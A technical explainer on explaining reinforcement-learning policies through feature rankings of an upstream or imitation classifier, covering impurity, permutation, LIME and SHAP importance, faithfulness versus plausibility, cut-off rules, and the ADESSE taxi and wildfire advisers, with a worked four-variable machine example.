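# Explaining reinforcement-learning decisions by a classifier's most influential inputs, and testing whether the explanation is faithful

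## Explaining a policy by a few input variables

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the agent currently observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it made a decision. A popular way to explain a decision is to list the few measurements that supposedly mattered most. Researchers often get this list by ranking the inputs of a second model, a classifier, and keeping the top few. How much the list reveals about the policy depends on how the classifier is connected to it, which varies considerably between published systems.

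### The parts of the problem

At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is the information available about its surroundings. It chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) treats a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. A feature, or input variable, is one measured quantity that goes into a model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the velocity of an autonomous vehicle as an example.

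The return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from time t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Because the return includes later rewards, a good policy may choose an action with a low immediate reward, and a variable can matter to a decision without affecting the next reward.

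A classifier has a simpler task than a policy. It learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes, such as faulty and sound, and usually gives a probability for each class. It takes no actions and collects no rewards, and its output is judged against the correct label. An input that matters a great deal to the label may matter little to the policy's choice of action, or the other way round, and this mismatch causes most of the problems with explanations borrowed from classifiers.

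People want explanations of a policy's decisions because an opaque policy is hard to trust or debug. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) names healthcare, autonomous driving and financial risk assessment as fields with this problem. People want the explanations to be short because policies take in so many variables. The intensive-care data that Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used for a sepsis policy in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* contain 47 variables, from which the policy has to set the doses of two treatments. A table of 47 attributions, each a number for how much one input contributed to the model's output, would be of little use at a bedside.

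Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe a milder form of the problem in *ADESSE*, where a standard explanation method for a system that advises taxi drivers produced five separate maps of the city grid at every step. They hypothesized that so many maps overwhelm people, and their replacement includes a short list of top-ranked inputs, six in one example. These reasons for shortening an explanation all concern how easy it is to read, and a list of three variables is easier to read than a list of 47 even if the policy uses all 47.

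### A machine with four inputs

A small invented case lets anyone check the distinctions by hand. A machine has four yes/no variables: whether it vibrates (V), whether its temperature is high (T), whether it carries a heavy load (L) and whether a spare part is in stock (P). Each equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each is true half the time, independently of the others, so the sixteen possible states are equally likely. A classifier estimates the probability of a fault:

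f = 0.03 + 0.60V + 0.30T + 0.04L

The policy receives two inputs, f and P. If f is under 0.5, it runs the machine. Otherwise it repairs the machine if P = 1 and slows it down if P = 0.

Suppose the machine vibrates and is hot under a light load. Then f = 0.03 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.93, and the policy chooses a repair if the part is in stock and a slowdown if it is not, although the fault probability is the same in both cases. If the load is heavy but the machine is neither vibrating nor hot, f is 0.07 and the policy lets the machine run whether or not the part is in stock.

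The written rule stands in for a learned policy. A real policy would be a network trained with rewards, and its dependence on each variable would be unknown. Because this rule is written out, anyone can see what its decisions depend on and check an explanation against that.

### Where the classifier comes in

Saulières notes that the best-known tools for ranking inputs were first used on classifiers. This is presumably one reason why so many explanations of policies use a classifier. The classifier can be used in any of three places.

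In the machine example, the classifier's output is an input to the policy. The taxi adviser works the same way, with a network that predicts pick-up requests and a policy that turns the prediction and the current state into advice. Ranking the predictor's inputs in such a system describes the prediction. For the machine, an engineer can use the ranking to see why f is high. The ranking cannot include P, which is not an input to the classifier, although P alone determines whether the policy chooses repair or slowdown. The ranking also doesn't show where the policy's threshold lies, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether a given change in f would change the action.

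The policy of one controller for industrial compressed air receives the air pressure, a forecast and the current levels of the compressors. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports attributions for the policy itself, computed on 120 sampled states. Pressure ranked first in every configuration, and the first forecast value ranked second. Ranking only the forecaster's inputs would have explained the forecast but not the policy's response to pressure, its most influential input.

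A designer can also use a classifier, or another kind of predictor, to choose the policy's inputs before training the policy. Starting with dozens of candidate variables, the designer trains the predictor, keeps the variables it depends on most, and trains the policy on those alone. The ranking then describes how the designer chose the inputs, but doesn't show which of them the policy uses, or how. Unlike the other two arrangements, this one guarantees that the policy cannot respond directly to an excluded variable, though it may get the same information from a correlated one.

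The variables that remain after selection may also be a poor set. Ma and colleagues discuss selecting variables by how well they predict the immediate reward, and point out that this misses any variable that affects later rewards through the next state. The machine example has a cruder version of the same problem. Stock levels do not help predict faults, so a designer who kept only good fault predictors would drop P, and a policy trained on the remaining variables would have no information about when a repair was possible.

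The remaining arrangement is to record what the policy does after training, then train a simpler model to predict the action from the state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an ordinary classification problem with the action as the label. *ReShap* (2026), a recent example, records every state the policy visits and the action it chooses, then fits decision trees and two kinds of regression to the full record. Many papers call the simpler model a surrogate, though "imitation classifier" is a plainer name. Saulières lists 34 works that build a readable surrogate, half of them decision trees, and 54 that train a readable policy from the start and so need no second model.

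An imitation classifier for the machine would learn from states labelled run, repair or slow. Its inputs would be V, T, L and P, so P could now appear in the ranking. An imitation classifier is closer to the policy than a fault classifier is, but the ranking still describes the classifier. Milani and colleagues write that the explanation "is still the approximated model, not the original policy". The imitation classifier has learned only from states that came up while the policy was running, and it may go wrong in others. If two inputs nearly always move together, it may also rely on one where the policy relies on the other and still reproduce the policy's actions.

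Some published rankings fit none of these arrangements cleanly. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) trained classifiers on 21 variables to predict whether a patient would relapse within 52 weeks. They also derived a policy that sets the intensity of herbal treatment at each visit. The policy's state consists of six measurements, one of which, haemoglobin, is not among the top twelve predictors of relapse. The ranking, which puts medication adherence first, is informative about relapse, but it does not give the policy's reasons, because the predicted risk of relapse is not part of the policy's state.

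### Faithful, plausible, accurate, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Papers on explanation often conflate the two. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language processing, but their definitions also apply to policies. A list of input variables is faithful if the policy's decisions depend on the variables it names and not on the ones it omits.

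An engineer who reads that the machine slowed down because it was vibrating and hot will probably accept this explanation, even if the policy ignored temperature. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

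Medical papers often argue that a policy's explanation is plausible. In *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* (2022), Guo, Li and colleagues trained a policy to recommend drugs, using the records of 13,762 intensive-care patients. They then used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to calculate how important each input was to the doctors' policy and to the learned one. They concluded that the learned strategies were clinically interpretable and relied on sensible clinical features. "Sensible" is a judgement about whether doctors recognise the variables. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) likewise calls its treatment decisions "clinically interpretable". But a policy could depend on a quirk of a hospital's record-keeping even if the top-ranked inputs of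 a classifier trained to imitate it looked sensible.

Even if the fault classifier predicts faults very accurately, a ranking of its inputs could still be an unfaithful account of what the policy does. If a policy makes a bad decision for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to give that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human-provided correct answers in tests of faithfulness, because they bias the test towards what people think the model should do.

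Usefulness to a reader is the easiest of these to confuse with faithfulness, because a user study looks like direct evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task. The highlights are useful but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. So even a large improvement in users' performance cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

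One simple measure that leaves human opinion out is action agreement: the share of states in which two decision rules, or one rule with full and with reduced inputs, choose the same action. For rules π and π′ over N equally weighted states,

action agreement = (number of states where π(s) = π′(s)) / N

In the machine N is 16, so each disagreement lowers the score by one sixteenth. Papers on surrogates usually call this comparison between policy and imitator fidelity. It treats all disagreements alike, although slowing a sound machine and running a faulty one may affect the return very differently. It also compares only the choices, not how they were produced. This hardly matters in the machine, because two rules that agree in all sixteen states must depend on the same variables. But in real data some combinations of inputs never occur, so two rules can agree in every recorded state while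 using different variables.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation approximates the model and so loses information. There is no settled way to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

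### Three meanings of "pruning"

The literature uses "pruning" for three operations, and a reader who mixes them up will draw wrong conclusions about the policy.

A pruned explanation includes only the dominant variables, which are those with the largest attributions. Pruning the explanation makes it shorter without changing the policy.

Some papers also use "feature pruning" to mean removing an input from a model. Li and colleagues use "prune" for dropping correlated variables before training. Inputs can also be removed after training. *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* (2025), which studies radio links between vehicles, describes an algorithm that masks a trained network's lowest-ranked inputs, measures the change in average performance, and removes inputs while the change stays below a set threshold. "Input removal" is a clearer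 name for withholding a variable from a trained policy to test it.

In work on making networks smaller and faster, pruning usually means deleting weights or whole units inside the network. The pruned network may still take every input it had before.

If an engineer prunes the machine's explanation to "vibration", this shortens the text but does not change the policy, which still takes the stock of spare parts into account before every repair.

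## Ranking a classifier's inputs and choosing a cut-off

An engineer who wants to shorten the machine's explanation to "vibration" needs a ranking of the classifier's inputs and a rule for how many to keep. Most published rankings come from one of four methods. These methods measure different things, so they can rank the same classifier's inputs differently. The machine figures below assume that faults occur with the probability f that the classifier gives.

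### Impurity in tree models

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests on its inputs, such as whether a machine vibrates. Each test splits a group of training cases in two, and the training algorithm picks the split that leaves the two groups purest, meaning closest to containing a single class each. Impurity importance adds up these improvements for each input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, give the formula for input k in one tree:

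importance of k = Σ (Nₜ / n) · Δₜ

The sum runs over the splits t that use k. Nₜ is the number of training cases that reach split t, n is the size of the training set, and Δₜ is the fall in impurity. A random forest averages the result over its trees. For boosted trees, which are trained in sequence to correct earlier trees' errors, a similar sum is usually called gain.

In the machine, a split on vibration separates states with an average fault probability of 0.80 from states with an average of 0.20. This split reduces impurity, measured as variance, by 0.09. A split on temperature reduces it by 0.0225, and a split on load by 0.0004. In a tree trained on unlimited data, vibration would therefore account for 80% of the total reduction, temperature for 20% and load for 0.4%.

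Training computes these improvements anyway, so the ranking takes almost no extra computation, but it is biased towards inputs with many possible values. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) ran 1,000 simulations, each with 120 cases and five inputs unrelated to the outcome. One input was continuous and the others had between two and twenty categories. The impurity ranking strongly favoured the continuous input and the ones with many categories. An input with many values offers many places to split, and one of them is likely to separate the training cases well by chance. If the machine's records gave the load in kilograms instead of as heavy or light, L would probably rank higher for this reason alone.

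Useless inputs don't score zero either. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) found positive scores for all five inputs, although none could predict the outcome. Li and colleagues proved that the expected total credit going to such inputs is at most proportional to

d · log(np) / m

where d is the depth of the trees, p the number of inputs and m the smallest number of cases allowed in a final group. The bound is loosest for deep trees with small final groups, which are what people usually grow in a random forest. A common repair is to score the splits on cases that the tree did not train on. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer another correction that removes the bias towards many-valued inputs and runs almost as fast as the ordinary calculation. With a correction of this kind,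 impurity is a reasonable first look at a tree model with a great many inputs. Without one, it is hard to justify for the mixture of yes/no and continuous variables in a typical hospital record.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance works for any classifier. The researcher measures the classifier's error on a set of cases, shuffles one input's values among the cases, and measures the error again. The shuffled input keeps its range of values but loses its connection with the outcome. For input j and N cases,

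importance of j = (1/N) Σ [ L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − L(y, f(x)) ]

where L is a loss, a number for how wrong the prediction f(x) is when the true answer is y.

The choice of loss can strongly affect the importance scores. With squared error, the machine's inputs score 0.18, 0.045 and 0.0008, the same shares as for impurity, so temperature has a fifth of the total importance. The researcher could instead count correct labels, labelling a machine "fault" whenever f is at least 0.5. A vibrating machine always has an f of at least 0.63, and a still one never gets above 0.37, so the label depends only on vibration. Shuffling V lowers the accuracy from 80% to 50%, but shuffling T or L does not change it, so temperature has no importance under this loss.

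The method needs little computation because the classifier never has to be retrained, and each shuffle takes one prediction per case. It is also less prone to the bias towards inputs with many values. In the 2007 simulations, useless inputs scored close to zero on average, although the scores of inputs with many categories varied more from run to run.

Permutation importance can be seriously misleading when inputs are correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for them without having seen any in training. The errors on these impossible cases then count towards pregnancy's importance. Their simulations used ten inputs with known effects, including two with a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked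 the correlated pair above three inputs with exactly the same effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models kept the right order because their straight-line fit stays accurate in regions without training data.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffling. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed shuffling an input only among cases with similar values for the inputs correlated with it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predict each input from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. These methods are less simple than unrestricted shuffling because they need a model of how the inputs depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch also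 recommend retraining the classifier without the input. This avoids impossible cases, but the retrained model is not the classifier the researcher set out to explain.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction at a time. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the standard version for tables of data:

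1. Divide each numerical input into bins, four by default.
2. Create artificial cases by picking a bin at random for each input and drawing a value from it.
3. Run the classifier on every artificial case.
4. Give each artificial case the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of inputs whose bin differs from that of the real case and ν is a setting called the kernel width.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from whether each input is in the same bin as in the real case, and report the largest coefficients.

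The machine's inputs need no bins because they are already yes or no. For a machine that vibrates and is hot under a light load, the coefficients are 0.60, 0.30 and −0.04, which gives shares of 64%, 32% and 4%. The weights make no difference here because f is linear.

The bins make LIME's output easy to read because it can include a range, such as a temperature between two values, instead of just "temperature". Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that inputs the classifier does not use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But they found artefacts for tree models that could mislead a reader, and showed that some kernel widths make a coefficient zero even though the classifier uses the input.

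There is no agreed way to set LIME's kernel width. *s-LIME* (2022) points out that the software uses 0.75 without explanation, and that a width of 0.1 reduced every coefficient to zero on a wine dataset. *Green LIME* (2025) adds that many artificial cases lie so far from the real one that their weights are barely above zero, which wastes calls to the classifier. Randomness also makes the explanations unstable. *S-LIME* (2021), a different paper, reports that several runs on the same case and the same forest of 500 trees gave different explanations each time. More artificial cases would steady the results, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Producing one list for a whole dataset would require combining many of these unstable local fits, so LIME is the weakest of the four methods for choosing dominant variables.

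### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In an explanation, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the expected output given only the values of the inputs in the set S. With F as the set of all inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

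φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula therefore reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages what i adds when its turn comes.

In the machine example, the average of f is 0.50. For the machine that vibrates and is hot under a light load, revealing vibration raises the expected f to 0.80, then revealing temperature raises it to 0.95, and revealing load lowers it to 0.93, the actual prediction. These changes of 0.30, 0.15 and −0.02 are the Shapley values. They are the same in any order because f adds up its inputs.

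The order in which inputs are considered matters when they interact. Suppose another classifier outputs 1 for machines that are both vibrating and hot, and 0 for all others. Its average output is 0.25. For a hot, vibrating machine, whichever input comes first adds 0.25 and the other adds 0.50, so each input's average over the two orders is 0.375.

Researchers usually rank inputs over a dataset by their mean absolute Shapley values. Across the machine's sixteen states, these are 0.30 for V, 0.15 for T and 0.02 for L, or 64%, 32% and 4% of the total. V and T together account for 96%. P has no Shapley value because it is not an input of the classifier.

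*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values. It proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The values must sum to the prediction, absent inputs must get zero, and an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The first condition is the most useful in practice, because it makes it meaningful to call V's share 64% and lets one set of numbers describe both a single case and a dataset.

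Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they require the output for every one of the 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n inputs, as *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) explains. That is seven combinations for the machine and about 141 trillion for the 47 variables in the intensive-care data. Kernel SHAP therefore samples combinations and fits a weighted regression, much like LIME, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) added ways to estimate the uncertainty and detect when enough combinations have been sampled. Tree SHAP, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes as an extension for tree models, uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling.

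SHAP's conditions govern how credit is divided among a model's inputs, but they do not correct a model that relies on the wrong inputs. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that a random forest's preference for inputs with many values affects its SHAP values as well as its impurity scores. In the simulations of *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), Tree SHAP found a single informative input with few values where impurity importance failed. But when correlation was strong and the signal was weak, both methods ranked pure noise above the inputs that mattered.

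The machine has no noise and no correlations, yet the shares still depend on the method:

| Method | V | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity, unlimited data | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Permutation, squared error | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Permutation, accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, any one state | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| SHAP, fault probability | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| SHAP, fault label | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Impurity and squared error both square the effects, which widens the gap between large and small ones. V's effect is twice T's, so V's score is four times T's.

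### Choices that change a ranking

SHAP gives one ranking for the fault probability and another for the yes/no label, as the table's last two rows show. A classifier with several classes has a separate set of attributions for each. Bracht, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning identifies clinical sepsis phenotypes that translate to the plasma proteome*, trained a forest to sort sepsis patients into three types. High liver enzymes distinguished the sickest type, while base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance, separated the other two. A single list for the whole classifier makes it less clear which input distinguishes which type.

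A ranking for one case can also differ from the ranking for the dataset. Suppose only one machine in ten vibrates, while the formula for f stays the same. Vibration now contributes 0.54 to the prediction for a vibrating machine and −0.06 for a still one. Its mean absolute value is 0.108, so temperature, still at 0.15, ranks first. Yet vibration remains by far the largest contribution for every vibrating machine, so the dataset's ranking would mislead an engineer examining one.

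SHAP also needs background data, a sample of cases from which it fills in the inputs not yet revealed. With all sixteen states as background, a vibrating machine gets 0.30 for vibration. If the background contains only vibrating machines, perhaps because the records come from a repair shop, the machine gets zero for vibration. Both values are correct, but the first compares the machine with a typical machine and the second compares it with other vibrating machines. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the background.

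Correlated inputs cause the most confusion. If we add a second vibration sensor that always agrees with the first, a classifier with a coefficient of 0.30 on each sensor makes exactly the same predictions as before. Each sensor now has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.15, the same as temperature, so a list of the top two inputs might name both sensors and leave out temperature. Permutation does worse because each sensor scores 0.045, compared with 0.18 for the single sensor, so half of vibration's importance disappears even if the reader adds the two scores.

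This happens in real data. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, trains a forest on breast cancer records and gets 97% of test cases right. Shuffling any single input of the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, which would suggest that no input matters. The guide then groups correlated inputs and keeps one from each group. A forest retrained on this smaller set is again 97% accurate.

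Hooker and Mentch found the opposite error, with correlated inputs ranked too high. The two findings are compatible because shuffling an input can affect its score in both directions. The model can rely on a correlated input instead, which lowers the shuffled input's score, but shuffling also creates impossible combinations of input values, which raise it. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the data.

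Now suppose the classifier uses only the original sensor. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through conditional expectations, so the hidden inputs take the values they tend to have given the revealed ones. The unused second sensor then gets 0.15, the same as the original, because the original's reading can be inferred from it. Most software makes the simpler assumption that the inputs are independent, and then the unused sensor correctly gets zero. The simpler version is better here for finding out what the classifier uses. But it relies on the same kind of impossible case that makes permutation importance misleading, as Borgonovo and colleagues point out.

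### Where to cut the list

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of inputs. *An integrated explainable AI framework with counterfactual optimization for decision support* (Jahan, Maua and colleagues, 2026) ranks the inputs of models that predict which employees will resign and which customers will leave. It averages the absolute SHAP values for each input, divides each average by the total of the averages, and keeps at most ten of the inputs that a manager could change. A fixed number guarantees a short list, but it can drop an eleventh input that is nearly as important as the tenth.

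A cut-off set as a share of total attribution adapts to the scores. At a threshold of 90%, SHAP keeps V and T in the machine's list. At 75%, SHAP still keeps both, while permutation with squared error keeps only V, so a percentage means little unless the method is named. Averaging also gives rare inputs low scores. A yes/no input that is true in 1% of cases and raises the output by 0.5 has a mean absolute Shapley value of about 0.01, half that of load. Almost any cut-off would remove it, although it would dominate the prediction whenever it was true.

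Other rules test the classifier at different list lengths. Recursive elimination trains a model, removes the lowest-ranked inputs and repeats. The best length often scores higher than the others by no more than chance could explain, so many researchers add a one-standard-error rule, which picks the shortest list whose average score is within one standard error of the best.

Chen, Zhang and Qie (2026), in *Development of an interpretable machine-learning model to predict insufficient functional improvement*, applied this rule to records of 1,320 stroke patients who received exercise therapy in water. They removed 20% of the remaining inputs at each step and compared lists of 5, 10, 15 and more inputs by AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who improves too little than to one who improves enough. Fifteen inputs gave the highest average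 AUC, but they kept five under the rule. On 534 later patients, the model with five inputs had an AUC of 0.818. A second model also used information from the first two weeks of treatment. It did best with ten inputs, and they kept all ten, but its AUC was no better, at 0.814.

Five was the shortest length Chen and colleagues tried, so four or three might also have passed. They used impurity importance to choose which inputs to keep, and the published SHAP ranking covers only the five that were left. They warn that correlated predictors can swap ranks or divide credit, and that brain imaging may have ranked low because the hospital's records of it were coarse.

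Bracht and colleagues worked in the other direction, adding inputs one at a time. They first removed one of each pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.7 and ranked the rest by SHAP over 100 random splits of the training data. Recall, the share of each type's patients that the classifier finds, rose little after the seventh input. With seven inputs, recall was 0.839 and the AUC was 0.95. Scores on the training data were more than 0.1 higher, which the paper attributes to overfitting, probably from too few patients. The study had 384 patients, only 26 of them of the sickest type, so recall may well level off at a different number of inputs in a larger sample.

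The same rule would make the machine's list shorter than the other rules do. A classifier that uses only vibration labels 80% of states correctly, and adding temperature and load doesn't improve this, so judged by accuracy, the list should contain only vibration.

Recursive elimination and stepwise addition directly preserve the classifier's accuracy. Keeping a share of attribution preserves it more loosely, by retaining the inputs that account for most of the classifier's output, and keeping a fixed number of inputs relies on the ranking to preserve it. None of these calculations includes an action or a return. If the engineer raises the policy's threshold for f from 0.5 to 0.9, the machine keeps running unless it is both vibrating and hot. The policy now makes different decisions, but every figure in the table stays the same, and each method keeps the same inputs.

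## Explaining a policy through the predictor that feeds it

A ranking of the classifier's inputs can still help explain the machine's decisions if the engineer also knows how the policy responds to f. The clearest published example of a policy with an upstream predictor comes from ADESSE, a method by Schleibaum and colleagues for explaining taxi advice.

### How an input reaches the action

For a policy with an upstream predictor, the choice of action is

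a = π(f(x), z)

where x stands for the predictor's inputs, f(x) for its prediction and z for everything else the policy receives. A variable that appears only in x has to change the prediction, and the change in the prediction has to change the action. In the machine, a high temperature always raises f by 0.30. But only vibration can take f across the threshold of 0.5, so the temperature never changes the action. If the engineer moves the threshold to 0.95, a heavy load decides what happens to every hot, vibrating machine, because it takes f from 0.93 to 0.97. Load adds only 0.04 to f and comes last in every ranking of the classifier's inputs.

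Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, describe the same effect in systems where a program called an optimiser computes the best plan for a forecast. For example, a battery operator might forecast electricity prices to decide when to charge. They divide the possible forecasts into regions, with one decision for each region. An input can move the forecast a long way within a region without changing the decision, while a small move across a border changes it. A policy that picks from a fixed set of actions divides up its inputs in the same way. However, an optimiser's borders follow from a written objective, whereas finding a neural policy's borders usually requires running it many times.

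Some variables also go straight to the policy. P does this in the machine, and in other systems a variable may be an input to both models. Suppose q is the probability that the policy chooses a certain action, and q varies smoothly. If zᵢ is the copy of xᵢ that the policy receives directly, the chain rule gives

dq/dxᵢ = (∂q/∂f) · (∂f/∂xᵢ) + ∂q/∂zᵢ

An attribution for the predictor measures only ∂f/∂xᵢ. This is enough to rank the inputs by their effect on q if the prediction is a single number and no input takes the direct route, because ∂q/∂f is then the same for every input. The ranking holds only for small changes. It fails when the policy has a threshold, as the machine's does, or when the predictor gives the policy many predictions at once, as the taxi adviser's does.

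### ADESSE's two advisers

Schleibaum and colleagues built one adviser for a taxi driver and another for the operator of a firefighting aircraft. The taxi moves up to two cells per ten-minute step on a 20-by-20 grid. It receives a reward of 10 for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 for every step it drives empty. A neural network forecasts the number of pick-up requests in each cell for the next step from 20 inputs, including the cell's recent requests, the hour, the weather and whether the day is a public holiday. The data came from 186 million taxi trips in New York, and the forecasts were off by 1.26 trips per cell on average. The policy recommends a move based on these forecasts, the number of available taxis in each cell and the taxi's location.

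In the wildfire version, the network estimates the probability of fire in each cell of a forest from the amount of fuel there, whether the cell is burning, and where the aircraft is. The policy receives the estimates and advises the operator to extinguish, stay or move.

The taxi network outputs counts and the wildfire network outputs probabilities, rather than class labels. SHAP works for both because it can divide any numeric output among the inputs.

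The two systems differ in how information reaches the policy. The number of available taxis is not among the forecaster's 20 inputs, so the taxi policy receives it only directly. In the forest system, fuel and burning status go both to the fire predictor and directly to the policy. A ranking of the fire predictor's inputs could place fuel low even if the policy relied heavily on the fuel map it receives directly.

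### The list, the heatmap and the arrows

Only one of the three parts of an ADESSE explanation uses SHAP. It is a short list of the network inputs that SHAP ranks highest for one forecast in one cell. The driver can ask for the list for the taxi's current cell, the cell the policy recommends, or any of the next few cells on the recommended route. If recent requests top the list for the recommended cell, the driver learns why the network expects customers there. But the policy's choice of that cell over others may have depended on the forecasts for those other cells and on how many taxis were in them. The list covers only one of the 400 forecasts, and it can't include the available taxis.

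The heatmap fills some of this gap. For each cell g it shows an index that combines the policy's main inputs:

φ(g) = η · ρ(g)/τ(g) + (1 − η) · ρ(g)·|G| / Σρ

if τ(g) is above zero, and φ(g) = 0 otherwise. Here ρ(g) is the forecast number of requests in the cell, τ(g) the number of available taxis, |G| the number of cells and Σρ the total forecast for the grid. Schleibaum and colleagues set η to 0.75, so the ratio of demand to supply gets three times the weight of the comparison with an average cell.

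Suppose the average cell has a forecast of two requests. A cell with six requests and three taxis then scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, and with only one taxi it would score 5.25. With no taxis it scores 0, the same as a cell where nobody wants a ride, although six passengers and no competition should be attractive. The formula is based on a ratio commonly used in the taxi business, not on the trained policy, so two policies that gave opposite advice from the same inputs would have identical heatmaps. The wildfire index, which combines fuel, fire risk and burning status, has the same limitation.

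The arrows do come from the policy. For each cell, ADESSE places the taxi there, keeps all other inputs the same and draws the action with the highest Q-value. A Q-value is the policy's estimate of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The shade of the arrow depends on the state importance

I(g) = max Q − min Q

taken over all the actions available in that cell. If every action has the same Q-value, the choice doesn't matter and the arrow is pale. A dark arrow means that the worst move would cost a lot compared with the best one, though the second-best move may be nearly as good as the best. ADESSE also rescales I(g) at every step so that the lowest value on the grid becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The darkest arrow on a quiet night is thus as dark as the darkest one in rush hour.

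The arrows come directly from the policy's output, so they correctly show what it would recommend in each cell. But they show only how the advice varies with the taxi's location. A driver can't tell from them whether the advice would change if the forecast for a cell fell from six to three, and would need to know that to connect the short list to the action.

### Comparison with LIME

Schleibaum and colleagues compared ADESSE with LIME, which they applied to the whole adviser (the predictor and policy together) so that its coefficients described how the inputs influenced the advice. They did not use SHAP because it took more than two minutes for most of their models. They ran ADESSE and LIME on a laptop for grids of four sizes, ten times each, and recorded the size of the explanation and the average time to produce it.

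| Task and grid | Size, LIME | Size, ADESSE | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, ADESSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 10 × 10 | 710 | 240 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Taxi, 20 × 20 | 2,810 | 840 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Taxi, 80 × 80 | 44,810 | 12,840 | 41.2 | 25.5 |
| Wildfire, 10 × 10 | 300 | 240 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Wildfire, 80 × 80 | 19,200 | 12,840 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

ADESSE was faster and produced smaller explanations in every case, though its speed advantage in the taxi task shrank from a factor of eight on the smallest grid to 1.6 on the largest. A method could score well on both speed and size by leaving out everything the policy uses, so these results don't show that the explanations are faithful.

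In the user study, 28 people played a game as taxi drivers, once with ADESSE's explanations and once with LIME's. Each round lasted twelve steps, and half of the players started with each method. After each round, the players rated seven statements about the explanations on a five-point scale.

Satisfaction was higher with ADESSE on all seven statements, and every difference was statistically significant. Players also took about 27% less time per action, averaging 38.78 compared with 52.82 for LIME (p = 0.007). Average reward rose from 90.18 to 98.18, but the difference was not significant at the researchers' 0.05 level (p = 0.0796). The abstract mentions the higher reward without this qualification. The study had only 28 players, and a larger one might have confirmed the difference.

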